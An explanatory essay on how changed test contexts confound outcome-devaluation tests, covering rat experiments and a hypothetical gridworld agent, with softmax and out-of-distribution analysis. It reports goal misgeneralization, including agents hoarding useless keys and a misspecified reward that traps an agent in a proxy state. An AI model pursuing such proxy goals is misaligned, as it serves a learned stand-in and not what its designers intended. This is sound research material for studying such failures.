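# Generalization decrement in outcome devaluation tests of artificial agents

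## Outcome devaluation and the problem of a changed test

Outcome devaluation is a procedure from the study of animal learning. An experimenter teaches an animal an action that earns an outcome, usually food, then makes the outcome worthless and checks whether the animal still performs the action. Psychologists have used the procedure since at least 1981 to tell whether an animal performs an action for the sake of its outcome or out of habit. People who study artificial agents have begun to adopt it. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) sketch a version for trained AI agents as a way to compare theories of compulsive behaviour.

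The procedure has a weakness that is easy to overlook when the subject is a machine. A test after devaluation nearly always differs from training in more than the outcome's value, and those other differences alone can reduce the response. Psychologists call this reduction generalization decrement.

### Train, devalue, test

The procedure has three steps. First, a hungry rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. Second, the experimenter makes the food less valuable to the rat while it has no access to the lever. One method is to inject the rat with lithium chloride soon after it consumes the outcome, as Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) did with a sucrose solution in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. The injection makes the rat ill, and it comes to dislike what it ate or drank. Another method is to let the rat eat its fill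 of the food just before the test. Third, the rat gets the lever back, and the experimenter counts its presses in an extinction test. Pressing no longer brings food during this test, so the rat cannot learn the food's new value by pressing.

The food is withheld during the test because a rat that still received it would press, get something that now disgusts it, and press less the next time. That decline would show only that the rat learns from bad results. Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze*, explain that in extinction the devalued food never follows the response, so it cannot weaken a link between the sight of the lever and the press. If the rat nevertheless presses less, they argue, it must be drawing on an expectation of what the food is now worth. If training had only linked the cue to the movement, the rat should press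 as before. The standard inference is therefore that the rat was pressing for the food if its pressing falls, and was not if it keeps pressing.

The "must" in that argument is too strong. An extinction test rules out new learning during the test, but the rat may still press less because it has been ill or because the missing food makes the chamber unfamiliar. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, addressed this through their choice of control group. Their hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and received a second food regardless of whether they pressed. One group then learned an aversion to the food it had worked for, and the control group learned an aversion to the free food. Both groups were then tested on the lever without food. In two experiments, the rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less, and later tests confirmed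 that the two aversions were of comparable strength. Since both groups had acquired an aversion and were tested without food, neither fact explains the difference in pressing.

### Generalization decrement

Generalization is the transfer of a learned response to a stimulus that resembles the trained one. Pigeons trained to peck a key lit in one colour will also peck when it is lit in other colours, but they peck fastest at the training colour. Oxford University Press' *Glossary* to Bouton's textbook on learning and behavior defines generalization decrement as the decrease in this transfer as the two stimuli become less alike. In a devaluation test, it is a loss of responding caused by differences between the test and training situations.

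The idea grew out of early attempts to explain why responses spread from one stimulus to another. According to the university course text *Attention & Categorization*, Ivan Pavlov believed that similar stimuli excite neighbouring regions of the cortex, so excitation spreads between them. The American learning theorist Clark Hull also thought generalization was innate, but he did not explain it in terms of the brain. Another approach treats any stimulus as a set of features. A tone, for example, has a pitch, loudness, duration and location, and the learned response attaches to all of them. If some features change, only the remaining ones support the response. In the simplest version, with five features of equal weight, changing two would weaken the response by two fifths, even though the value of the food has not changed.

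Adding a stimulus can also reduce responding. An animal trained on a tone alone will often respond less when the tone is presented with a new light. The textbook's term for this is external inhibition, and the usual explanation is generalization decrement, meaning that the animal does not generalize well from the tone to the tone with the light. Psychologists also count internal states as part of the context of learning, and a rat that has just eaten for an hour is in a different state from when it learned the task hungry. Kosaki and colleagues therefore tested each rat twice, once after an hour with the reward pellets and once after an hour with its ordinary diet. The ordinary diet reduced the rat's hunger in the same way but did not devalue the pellets.

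### What an artificial agent learns

Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a picture of a maze, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a numerical reward. One run from start to finish is an episode. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. In most current agents the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

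The value of an action is the total reward that the agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less:

Q(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here R₁ is the reward on the next step, R₂ is the reward on the step after, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and picking up a key leads to a chest worth 1, which the agent opens on the sixth step, the key is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Setting the chest's reward to zero reduces the key's value to zero.

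Whether the agent's behaviour changes after devaluation depends on what it has stored. An agent with an internal model of its world, including what each place is worth, can change one value and recalculate those that depend on it. An agent that has stored only the figure 0.59, or only a tendency to walk towards keys, will behave as before until new experience corrects it. Carvalho and colleagues draw this contrast between planning from a model and relying on cached values. The first agent shows value tracking, which means it chooses actions according to what the outcome is now worth. The second has a value-blind policy, a learned rule from observations to actions that does not depend on the outcome's current worth. An agent with a successor representation falls between the two, since it stores a forecast of which states it will visit and combines that forecast with current rewards. This agent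 also adapts when only the rewards change, so even a sound result in a devaluation test is evidence of value tracking but provides little evidence about whether the agent plans.

An input is out of distribution if it is unlike the inputs, or sequences of inputs, that the network was trained on. Because training rewards a network for its behaviour on familiar inputs, its behaviour on unfamiliar ones is a side effect of that training, and a learned response may persist unchanged, weaken or disappear.

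### Means that turn into ends

Such a test is of interest partly because means can be mistaken for ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Her choice is the same in both cases. In the second case, an assistant that mistakes the means for the end will cook more vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

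They then show how severe the consequences of a small confusion of this kind can be. In their model, an agent spends most of its time in a waiting state that gives no reward. To reach its real goal, which gives a large reward M, it must pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and afterwards it returns to the waiting state. Suppose the reward function wrongly assigns M/20 to the intermediate state. If a full round takes a thousand steps, pursuing the goal earns roughly M/1000 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns M/20. The agent therefore stays there permanently, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average the model allows.

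In that example the mistake lies in the reward function. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar failure in an agent whose reward function was correct. In its Keys and Chests task, the agent moves through a maze, picking up keys and using one to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were of no use to it. Sometimes it even moved toward the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying, and tried to collect those for the rest of the episode.

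Good performance in training could not have revealed this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) contains a version of the task on a 13-by-13 grid, with two candidate goals, one that rewards only chests and one that also rewards keys. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to much the same behaviour. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the behaviour differs because an agent that values keys makes long detours to collect them.

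Outcome devaluation instead removes the value of the chests and leaves the number of keys unchanged. An agent that collects keys only as a means to open chests should then stop collecting them. If it continues, its key collecting no longer depends on the chests' value, but the test does not show whether the agent has come to value keys for themselves or collects them out of habit.

### The agent and the worthless chests

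Suppose an experimenter trains an agent in a gridworld, an environment of squares through which the agent moves one step at a time. Keys open gold chests, each chest gives a reward of 1, and an episode ends when the agent has opened the last chest it can. Schulz and Scheuber describe two ways to devalue an outcome for an artificial agent. The experimenter can set its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing the change, or tell the agent about the change directly. A gridworld agent cannot read instructions, so the experimenter uses a separate phase. In this phase, the agent moves among open chests that give no reward, with no keys present and learning still on. These chests are grey so that the agent can distinguish them. The experimenter then turns learning off and tests the agent in mazes with keys and closed grey chests. The chests stay shut whatever the agent does, so that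 the test takes place in extinction, and the experimenter counts the keys the agent collects.

The chests have changed colour as well as lost their value. The rewards that used to arrive every few steps have stopped, which can matter if the agent receives its past rewards as an input. Because no chest opens, no keys are used up, so the display of carried keys fills as it seldom did in training, and every episode runs to its time limit. These changes are all part of the test context, which is everything the agent receives during the test: observations, reward signals and episode structure.

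Even a change in episode length can expose an agent to situations it never met in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents in a gridworld could collect apples and shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. Another agent, trained on 100-step episodes, had met stretches with no monsters, and it behaved almost identically to the 200-step agent.

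Suppose the agent used to collect nine keys out of ten but collects only four in the test. One reading is that the agent tracks value. The chests are worthless and keys are useful only for opening chests, so it has largely stopped collecting them. The other reading is generalization decrement in a value-blind policy. The agent learned to approach keys in mazes with gold chests and a nearly empty key display, and this response weakens when the chests are grey and the display is full. If so, the agent would have collected just as few keys if the grey chests had still given reward. Both readings predict the same count, and both may be partly true of the same agent.

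In a rat experiment, the lever and the chamber can look the same before and after devaluation, but in a gridworld the agent may be able to recognise a worthless chest only by its appearance, so devaluing the chests also changes the agent's observations. Schulz and Scheuber recommend using as a baseline an identical copy of the agent that has not been through the treatment, run under the same conditions. If experimenters instead compare the test with the agent's own training record, they have changed both the value of the chests and the test context. They are then likely to make a reassuring mistake, taking a drop in key collection as a sign that keys are still only a means, when the agent may go back to hoarding them as soon as the maze looks familiar.

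Conversely, an agent may track the value of its outcomes but fail to show it, because it does not recognise the grey chests as the ones that gave no reward, or because longer episodes give it time to pick up more keys. Rats can behave similarly. In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, rats pressed less for a devalued food in the training context but not in a context they associated with junk food, and their overall rate of pressing did not reveal the difference.

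Collecting keys may be especially prone to this error because it comes early in a chain of actions. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sucrose (for example, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever), and then made them ill after they consumed sucrose. In the extinction test, the rats performed the second action less but the first as often as a control group did. The first action declined only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again before the test. An experimenter who had omitted this second tasting and counted only the first action would have attributed it to habit.

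## How altered observations, rewards and episodes lower responding

A value-blind policy does not represent the current value of a chest, so devaluing the chests cannot by itself change how often the agent collects keys. If the agent collects fewer keys, its inputs or its weights must have changed. The effect of an altered input is easiest to follow in an agent that chooses actions with a softmax rule.

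### From an unfamiliar input to a missed key

A policy network passes each observation through a series of layers. Every layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called features, and the last layer turns the final features into one score for each action. The softmax rule converts the scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(f_a) / Σ_b exp(f_b)

Here f_a is the score of action a, and the sum runs over all available actions. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) defines the score as the action's learned value multiplied by a constant β. The agent nearly always picks the highest-scoring action when β is large and chooses more evenly when β is small. In a value-blind policy, the scores reflect which actions earned reward during training.

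When an agent has two actions, such as stepping towards a key or away from it, the probability of the trained action depends only on the gap d between their scores. That probability is 1/(1 + e^−d), which is 0.98 for a gap of 4 and 0.73 for a gap of 1.

The gap depends on the final features z. Each score is a weighted sum of these features plus a constant called a bias, so

d = (w₁ − w₂)·z + (b₁ − b₂)

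where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two actions and b₁ and b₂ their biases. Training produces features that pull the two scores apart on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs the features are often smaller. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, measured this in image classifiers by rotating handwritten digits and adding noise to photographs. The stronger the alteration, the smaller the features in the later layers. They trace the effect to the weight matrices, which respond strongly only along the few directions that training inputs occupy. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of it, and in the end the biases determine most of the output.

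*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) shows that the length of the score vector is at most σ‖z‖ + ‖b‖, where z is the feature vector, σ is the largest factor by which the last layer's weights can stretch it, and ‖b‖ is the length of the bias vector, which was between 0.05 and 0.35 in the paper's measurements. Two scores in the vector can differ by at most √2 times its length, so short features keep the gap between them small. If the features shrink to a quarter of their length without changing direction, and the biases favour neither action, a gap of 4 becomes a gap of 1.

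Reaching a key takes several steps, so a modest loss per step compounds. The last column below assumes that ten steps must all be right and that the agent draws each one independently.

| Score gap | Probability of the right step | Ten right steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.04 |

An experimenter who counts keys would conclude that the response has almost vanished, although the agent still steps the right way nearly three times in four and the calculation did not involve the value of the chests. Requiring ten faultless steps is harsh, since an agent in an open grid can retrace a wrong step and lose only time. But a gridworld usually offers more than two moves. With four moves, where the right one scores highest and the other three score equally, the same change in the gap lowers the probability of the right step from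 0.95 to 0.48.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to agents. Kang and colleagues tested networks that classify images and text or predict the reward of a single decision, and they left Q-learning and policy-gradient methods, two common ways to train an agent, to later work. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs to fool a network. An experimenter can check for the shrinkage by recording an agent's features and scores in training and in the test and comparing them.

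### Altered observations

The grey chests and the full key display act directly by this route. The grey chests can do so from the first frame of the test, even if the agent has no memory. How much they matter depends on what the policy has learned to rely on. Recolouring the chests will change little if the policy responds only to the shape of a key, but the gap may collapse if it responds to keys only when gold chests are also present.

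How different the test looks from training is a poor guide to how much responding will fall. Kang and colleagues rated how unfamiliar a dataset was by training a small, separate network to distinguish it from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant the network could not tell them apart, and 1 meant it always could. Mazes with grey chests would score 1 because colour alone distinguishes them from the training mazes, even if the policy does not use colour.

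### Altered reward signals

If a policy receives only a picture of the maze, missing rewards cannot affect it once learning is off. Some agents, however, receive their last reward as an input. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained such agents on two-armed bandits, tasks in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown chances of paying. The agent was a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state h from one step to the next:

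h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1})

Here x_t is the current observation (in this task, the trial number), and the other two inputs are the last action and reward. The action scores depend on the past only through h_t. After 20,000 training episodes, the researchers froze the weights. The agent still learned within each new episode which arm gave more reward, and it lost less reward than two standard algorithms for such problems. Without the reward input, the agent performed at chance. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) reports a weaker dependence on reward input in language models that receive rewards in their prompts.

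This kind of agent receives the reward as another observation, and in an extinction test that observation is zero at every step. Single zeros are familiar because most training steps brought no reward, but a run of two hundred is not, and by then the hidden state may have drifted to values that never occurred in training. The gap between the scores can then shrink, much as it does when the agent is shown an unfamiliar picture.

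An agent trained on sparse rewards should therefore keep responding for longer in extinction, because the test is closer to its training. Animals often show this partial reinforcement extinction effect, in which a response that was rewarded only some of the time outlasts one that was always rewarded. *Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017) reviews the evidence. One explanation, which *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* adopts, is that occasional reward makes extinction harder to distinguish from training. The paper cites an artificial agent that showed the effect because it used the time since its last reward to tell situations apart. But Lowe and colleagues also discuss experiments in which the same subjects learned under both reward schedules and the consistently rewarded response lasted longer.

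How the experimenter alters the reward input also matters. A zero, a blank and a reward borrowed from another run are different inputs, and Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, warns against treating them as interchangeable. Xie trained networks to predict the choices of simulated decision-makers, then gave the networks another participant's rewards. In a condition where the simulated choices depended heavily on reward, the swap worsened the true model's predictions by 2.07 nats (a unit of log-likelihood), but the networks' predictions by only 0.08 to 0.46 nats. This may be partly because past choices already contain information about past rewards. A recurrent agent usually receives its past actions too, so a weak reaction to zeroed rewards would be poor evidence that reward has little influence on the agent.

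Other agents receive the return-to-go, which is the total reward still to come in the episode. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this number is not available at test time, so designers have to estimate it. After devaluation, no estimate seems neutral. The number from training is now wrong, and zero may have appeared in training only near the end of an episode.

### Altered episode structure

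In the overlong test episodes, a recurrent agent keeps updating its hidden state past the point where training episodes usually stopped. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) studied the same problem in language models in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*. They propose that recurrent models fail on long sequences because they reach hidden states that training never explored. In one model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), the spread of the hidden state had almost doubled by position 8,192. Training models for another 500 steps from a wider range of starting hidden states extended good performance from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000. This is good evidence for the explanation because it did not require longer training sequences.

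Agents can fail in a similar way when they run for longer than they did in training. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks of at most 500 steps, then ran them for 4,000 steps with frozen weights. By the end of a run in a single maze, an agent that kept its whole history reached fewer than one goal per 500 steps, while an agent that regularly rewrote a small memory reached about 27.

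Memory resets are another part of episode structure. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues cleared the hidden state at the start of every episode, whereas Wang, Xue and colleagues kept their agents' memory across repeated attempts at the same task. A test that clears memory more or less often than training did changes the information available to the agent, even if every picture and reward stays the same. In *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025), simulated robots that received zeros in place of their hidden states for the first 100 steps of an episode performed weakly, then recovered fully. When Wang, Xue and colleagues cleared their agent's long-term memory every 32 steps, it did worse on two tasks than an agent that had never had one. The trained policy evidently had no strategy that worked without that memory.

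The order of phases is also unusual, because training never included a stretch among open grey chests followed by a maze full of keys. Unless the experimenter clears the hidden state between the two, the agent enters the test with the first phase still in memory, which can influence its behaviour. When Wang, Xue and colleagues replaced an agent's memory of one room with a memory of another, the agent tended to start its next attempt with the place where the key had been in the other room.

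The devaluation phase may also change the weights, since learning is on. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues, 2020) explains that designers often add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading its choices and so keeps it exploring. In a phase without any reward, this bonus is almost the only thing left to maximise, so training pushes the policy towards random choice. The network uses the same layers for mazes with keys, so some of the randomness could spread to them. Key collecting would then fall for a reason other than the value of the chests or, strictly speaking, the test context.

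### Learning within the test

Missing rewards can also lower responding because the agent correctly infers that the action no longer produces a reward. During an extinction test, the agent can observe that the outcome has stopped coming, and it can make this inference even when its weights are frozen.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, argue that a recurrent meta-reinforcement learning agent's hidden state acts as a belief about which task it is facing, and that each reward updates this belief. In their simplest experiment, one of two arms always gave a reward and the other never did. The agent tried an arm at random and used the good one from then on, earning 9.5 out of 10 on average. They then trained a different agent, clearing its hidden state after every pull but giving it the task's identity as an input from the second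 pull onwards. It behaved in the same way, which suggests that the first agent's hidden state had been carrying the task's identity. Fang and Rajan (2025) report very fast learning of this kind in *From Memories to Maps*, where a transformer with frozen weights needed only a single reward to navigate new gridworlds almost as well as it ever would.

Suppose that in one training maze in ten the chests were jammed and never opened, and that in the other mazes nine attempts in ten succeeded. After n failed attempts, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the chests are jammed as

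0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ)

This is 0.53 after one failure and 0.92 after two. An agent that gives up on keys at that point is right to do so. It has responded as training taught it to, so its behaviour is not generalization decrement. The behaviour is also not value tracking in the sense that matters here, because the agent would have given up just as soon if the jammed chests had been full of gold.

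The same calculation shows why the partial reinforcement effect cannot be used to distinguish this kind of learning from generalization decrement. If only half the attempts succeeded in the ordinary mazes, the probability would pass 0.9 only after seven failures. Sparse rewards in training make a run of zeros both more familiar and weaker evidence that anything has changed.

Whether a fall in responding counts as learning therefore depends on what the agent encountered in training. In Alver and Precup's bandit, one of the two arms always gave a reward. If an experimenter stopped rewards from both, no training task would match what the agent received, and Bayes' rule would give zero divided by zero. The network's behavior would be only a by-product of its training on other tasks, so a fall in responding would be generalization decrement, even though missing rewards had triggered it. Real cases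 will often fall somewhere between learning and generalization decrement.

The timing of a fall in responding can help distinguish generalization decrement from new learning. A fall caused by altered observations, such as grey chests, can be present from the first step, whereas learning cannot begin until an expected reward fails to arrive. In animal research, *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* similarly distinguishes a drop that reflects poor transfer to a new context from one that reflects rapid extinction. Timing does not help when a long run of zero rewards causes the decrement, because that decrement also builds up gradually.

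### Responses that survive, change direction or grow

An unfamiliar input need not lower responding. The gap depends only on the part of z that lies along w₁ − w₂, so a shift in z with no component in that direction does not change it. Even when the gap shrinks, behaviour may barely change if the gap was large. For example, when it falls from 8 to 6, the chance of ten right steps in a row falls only from 0.997 to 0.976. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action changes its choice only when a different action scores highest. Sedlmeier and colleagues found that unfamiliar levels of a video game did not reliably make fully trained policies less decisive.

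An altered observation may also shift an agent to a different response. Kang and colleagues found that as inputs become less familiar, a network's output tends towards the constant answer that would have minimised the training loss had the network ignored its input. That constant depends on the loss. In one of their tasks, a network could sort an image into one of ten classes, earning 1 if right and −4 if wrong, or abstain and earn 0. A blind guess earned −3.5 on average, so a network trained to predict rewards abstained more as the images grew noisier. A network trained to name the correct class never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label. An experimenter who counted only classifications would have seen them decline in the first network and persist in the second, for reasons unrelated to any change in value.

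In agents, the new target may be another object. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents outside their training distribution tend to pursue objects that share particular features with the goal they trained on. If the gridworld also contained a gold-coloured ornament, an agent that had learned to pursue gold-coloured objects might spend its steps on the ornament and collect fewer keys.

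Responses can grow because many networks extend a trend in a straight line. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that networks made of rectified linear units, a very common building block, do this outside their training data and can become arbitrarily confident in the process. Suppose that the agent receives the number of keys it is carrying, that this number seldom exceeded two in training, and that the gap was 4 at two keys. If the gap rises by 0.5 with each extra key, it reaches 7 at eight keys, and the agent heads for the next key with near certainty. If the gap instead falls by 0.5 per key, it drops to 1. The agent hardly ever carried eight keys in training, so the designer has little reason to expect one slope rather than the other.

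These results are compatible with the shrinking features that Kang and colleagues measured. Their mathematical analysis assumes inputs of limited size, while the straight-line result concerns quantities that move further and further from the trained range. A recoloured chest is mainly a new pattern, so a smaller gap seems the better guess. An overlong episode can push a quantity out of range, for example if the agent receives the current step number as an input, as the bandit agents did.

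### Where the predictions differ

Value tracking and generalization decrement can both produce a fall in key collecting, but they differ in what they predict about other measurements.

| | Value tracking | Generalization decrement |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change | Follows the outcome's value, up or down | Follows the change in context, so a response can fall even if its outcome is now worth more |
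| Selectivity by outcome | Only actions that lead to the devalued outcome decline | Any action can decline if the altered input disturbs its score, whatever it earns |
| Return of the training context | Responding stays low as long as the agent can tell that the outcome is worthless | Responding recovers |

Devaluing the outcome to zero is a poor way to test the difference in direction. If the chests are worthless and the maze offers nothing else, every action has a value of zero, and a value-tracking softmax agent with two actions picks each half the time. A value-blind agent whose score gap has shrunk to zero does the same. The two accounts predict different behaviour if the outcome becomes harmful. Suppose an action leads straight to a reward of 1 and has a score gap of 4 over doing nothing. If the reward becomes −1, the value-tracking agent's gap becomes −4 and the probability of the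 action falls to 0.02. Shrinking features alone cannot push that probability below the level set by the biases, which is about one half if they favour neither action. Making the chests more valuable while still turning them grey would be equally informative, since only value tracking gives a reason to expect more key collecting.

Testing for selectivity requires at least two actions with different outcomes. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes an experiment in which rats learned two actions for two different foods. With a softmax policy, raw probabilities can make a general disruption look like a selective effect on one outcome. Suppose that one action has a gap of 4, the other a gap of 8, and an unfamiliar context halves both without changing either outcome's value. The probability of the weaker response falls from 0.98 to 0.88, while that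 of the stronger one falls only from 0.9997 to 0.98. Comparing log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), avoids this problem, because with two actions they equal the gap. Changing only one outcome's appearance can also disturb one action more than the other, so selectivity is evidence of value tracking only if the two contexts are equally unfamiliar.

Recovery is informative only when the restored part of the context does not indicate the outcome's value. If the experimenter turns the chests gold again, an agent that tracks value may go back to collecting keys too, because grey was its only sign that they were worthless. Emptying the key display or restoring the usual episode length does not indicate what the chests are worth, so if key collecting then returns while the chests are still grey, the earlier fall was probably not due to value. It may still have been due to learning within the test. Bouton (2021),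 in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes how an extinguished response can return when the context changes, since extinction suppresses the response in a particular context without erasing what the animal learned. Clearing a recurrent agent's hidden state could also restore responding by removing its belief that the chests are jammed. The experimenter can rule out learning within the test by looking at the agent's choices before the first expected reward has failed to arrive.

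## Animal experiments that separate a changed context from a changed value

Psychologists have changed a rat's test context without changing the value of its food, and have changed the food's value in one place and then tested the rat in another. They have most closely studied two contexts, the rat's hunger and the chamber that holds the lever, which have quite different effects.

### Hunger as part of the context

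A rat that learned to press a lever while hungry may press less when tested less hungry, either because food is worth less to it or because its state differs from its state in training. Balleine separated these explanations in 1992 by training hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then giving some of them an extinction test when they were no longer short of food. These rats pressed about as much as rats that were still hungry, unless they had eaten the pellets while not hungry between training and test, in which case they pressed less.

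All the less hungry rats took the test in the same state, so the state cannot explain why some pressed less than others. The rats differed in whether they had learned what a pellet is worth to a rat that is not hungry, a process psychologists call incentive learning. Generalization decrement would, if anything, predict the opposite result, because rats that had eaten pellets in the less hungry state had more experience of the two together and should have found the test less strange. A small decrement may still have gone undetected, but it would have affected both groups.

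Experiments with thirst give even stronger evidence because thirst can increase responding. The review *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for a sucrose solution. When the rats were later thirsty, they performed the action that had earned sucrose more, but only if they had already drunk the sucrose while thirsty. Generalization decrement cannot explain an increase in one action that depends on experience with that action's outcome.

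A replication of the hunger experiment also varied the length of training. After longer training, eating the pellets while less hungry no longer reduced pressing. A follow-up experiment traced this resistance to the number of pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, rather than to their extra practice with the lever, which might have formed a habit. When rats in a third experiment ate more pellets while less hungry, their pressing fell even after long training. Pressing had apparently still depended on the value of the pellets, but eating a few while less hungry had not been enough to revise a value learned from eating many while hungry.

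### Moving the rat to another chamber

Moving an animal to a new chamber reduces lever pressing by itself, whereas a change in hunger does not. The most useful experiment here is the fourth in a 2015 paper by Thrailkill and Bouton, which Steinfeld (2019) describes in detail in *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference*. Rats received either moderate or extensive training on a lever. Extensive training was 12 sessions with 30 food rewards each. Half of the rats in each group then received the food paired with lithium chloride. The other half received both at separate times, so they did not come to dislike the food. Every rat then took one extinction test in the training chamber and another in a chamber with a different smell, floor and wall pattern. The rats had spent time in this second chamber, but never with a lever.

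All groups pressed less in the second chamber. Among the moderately trained rats, those with the aversion pressed less than those without it, by about the same amount in both chambers. Among the extensively trained rats, the aversion made no difference in either chamber.

The extensively trained rats are a clear animal example of generalization decrement in a response that seems insensitive to value. Their pressing did not depend on the food's value, but it fell when they were moved to a second chamber. If the experimenters had tested them only in that chamber and compared the result with pressing in the first, they would have seen a fall after devaluation and might have mistaken it for sensitivity to the food's value.

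For the moderately trained rats, the same comparison would have exaggerated a real effect. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the pattern.

| Presses per minute | Training chamber | Second chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Food keeps its value | 20 | 14 |
| Food devalued | 12 | 6 |

Pressing falls from 20 to 6 presses per minute, with devaluation accounting for 8 of the 14 lost and the move to the second chamber for 6. Because the difference between devalued and control rats was the same in both chambers, Thrailkill and Bouton inferred that the goal-directed part of the behaviour transfers intact between chambers, whereas the habitual part depends on the chamber. This inference assumes that the two parts are additive. In the invented example, devaluation removes 40% of the pressing in the training chamber but 57% in the second, so the effect of value is proportionally larger in the second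 chamber. Whichever scale is right, the devalued rats press less than their controls in both chambers, which shows that value matters.

### When a move changes what controls the action

In the experiments described so far, the chamber affected only how much the animals pressed. Steinfeld's experiments suggest that it can also affect whether pressing depends on the outcome's value.

Steinfeld trained 16 rats to press a lever for three sessions in chamber A, few enough for pressing to remain goal-directed, and then for 12 sessions in chamber B, which should have turned it into a habit. Half of the rats were given an aversion to the food in sessions held in both chambers, and all of them were tested in both. In A, the rats with the aversion pressed significantly less than the others (p = 0.034), but in B the difference was not significant (p = 0.234). A second experiment, with 48 rats, added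 chamber C, where the rats had never had access to the lever before the test. Devaluation significantly reduced pressing in A (p = 0.019) and C (p = 0.014), but again not in B (p = 0.094). Steinfeld concluded that leaving the place where a habit formed is enough to restore goal-directed control.

This conclusion is less secure than the separate p-values suggest. Showing that devaluation matters more in one chamber than in another requires comparing the two effects directly, and that comparison was not significant in either experiment (p = 0.25 in the smaller one). The p-value of 0.094 in B is also weak evidence that value had no influence there. *Stimulus control of habits* objects more generally to identifying habits this way, because doing so treats a failure to find an effect as evidence that there is none.

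Other evidence, however, supports the idea that a change of context can restore sensitivity to devaluation. In another of Steinfeld's experiments, eight rats with an aversion and eight without had 12 training sessions in one chamber and then began extinction in a second. In the first extinction session, the rats with the aversion pressed much less than the others (p < 0.001). The difference was no longer significant in the second session and had almost disappeared by the third. Steinfeld notes that this conflicts with the earlier experiment by Thrailkill and Bouton, in which extensively trained rats remained insensitive to devaluation after the move. Bouton's review *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* reports later work that supports Steinfeld's result. Rats acquired a habit in one chamber and underwent extinction in a second, and when they pressed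 again in a third, their pressing depended on the food's value.

Bouton describes rats whose lever pressing had become a habit and did not fall after the food was paired with illness. Other rats had the same treatment but also received an unexpected half-hour meal of a different kind of pellet in their home cages just before the test. Devaluation did reduce their pressing. Bouton suggests that the surprising food either acted as a change of context or restored the rats' attention to what they were doing.

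A change of context can therefore mislead an experimenter even with a good control group. If rats with an aversion press less than rats without it in the same unfamiliar chamber, their pressing depends on value there. But it may not have depended on value in the training chamber, because the move may have changed which process controls pressing. To find out, the experimenter has to test both groups in the training chamber as well.

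### A devaluation that stays behind

The opposite error is to infer from a rat's continued pressing after devaluation that the action does not depend on its outcome's value. Bouton, Allan and colleagues (2021) show how this can happen in *Effect of context on the instrumental reinforcer devaluation effect*. Their rats learned to press a lever for food pellets in one chamber. Some then acquired an aversion to the pellets in that chamber, while others acquired it in their home cages. In the extinction test, the aversion reduced pressing only in the rats that had acquired it in the chamber.

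The home-cage rats also refused the pellets when the researchers offered them in the chamber where the rats had pressed the lever. Their dislike of the pellets was therefore not confined to the home cage, and in the extinction test they had worked for a food they would not have eaten.

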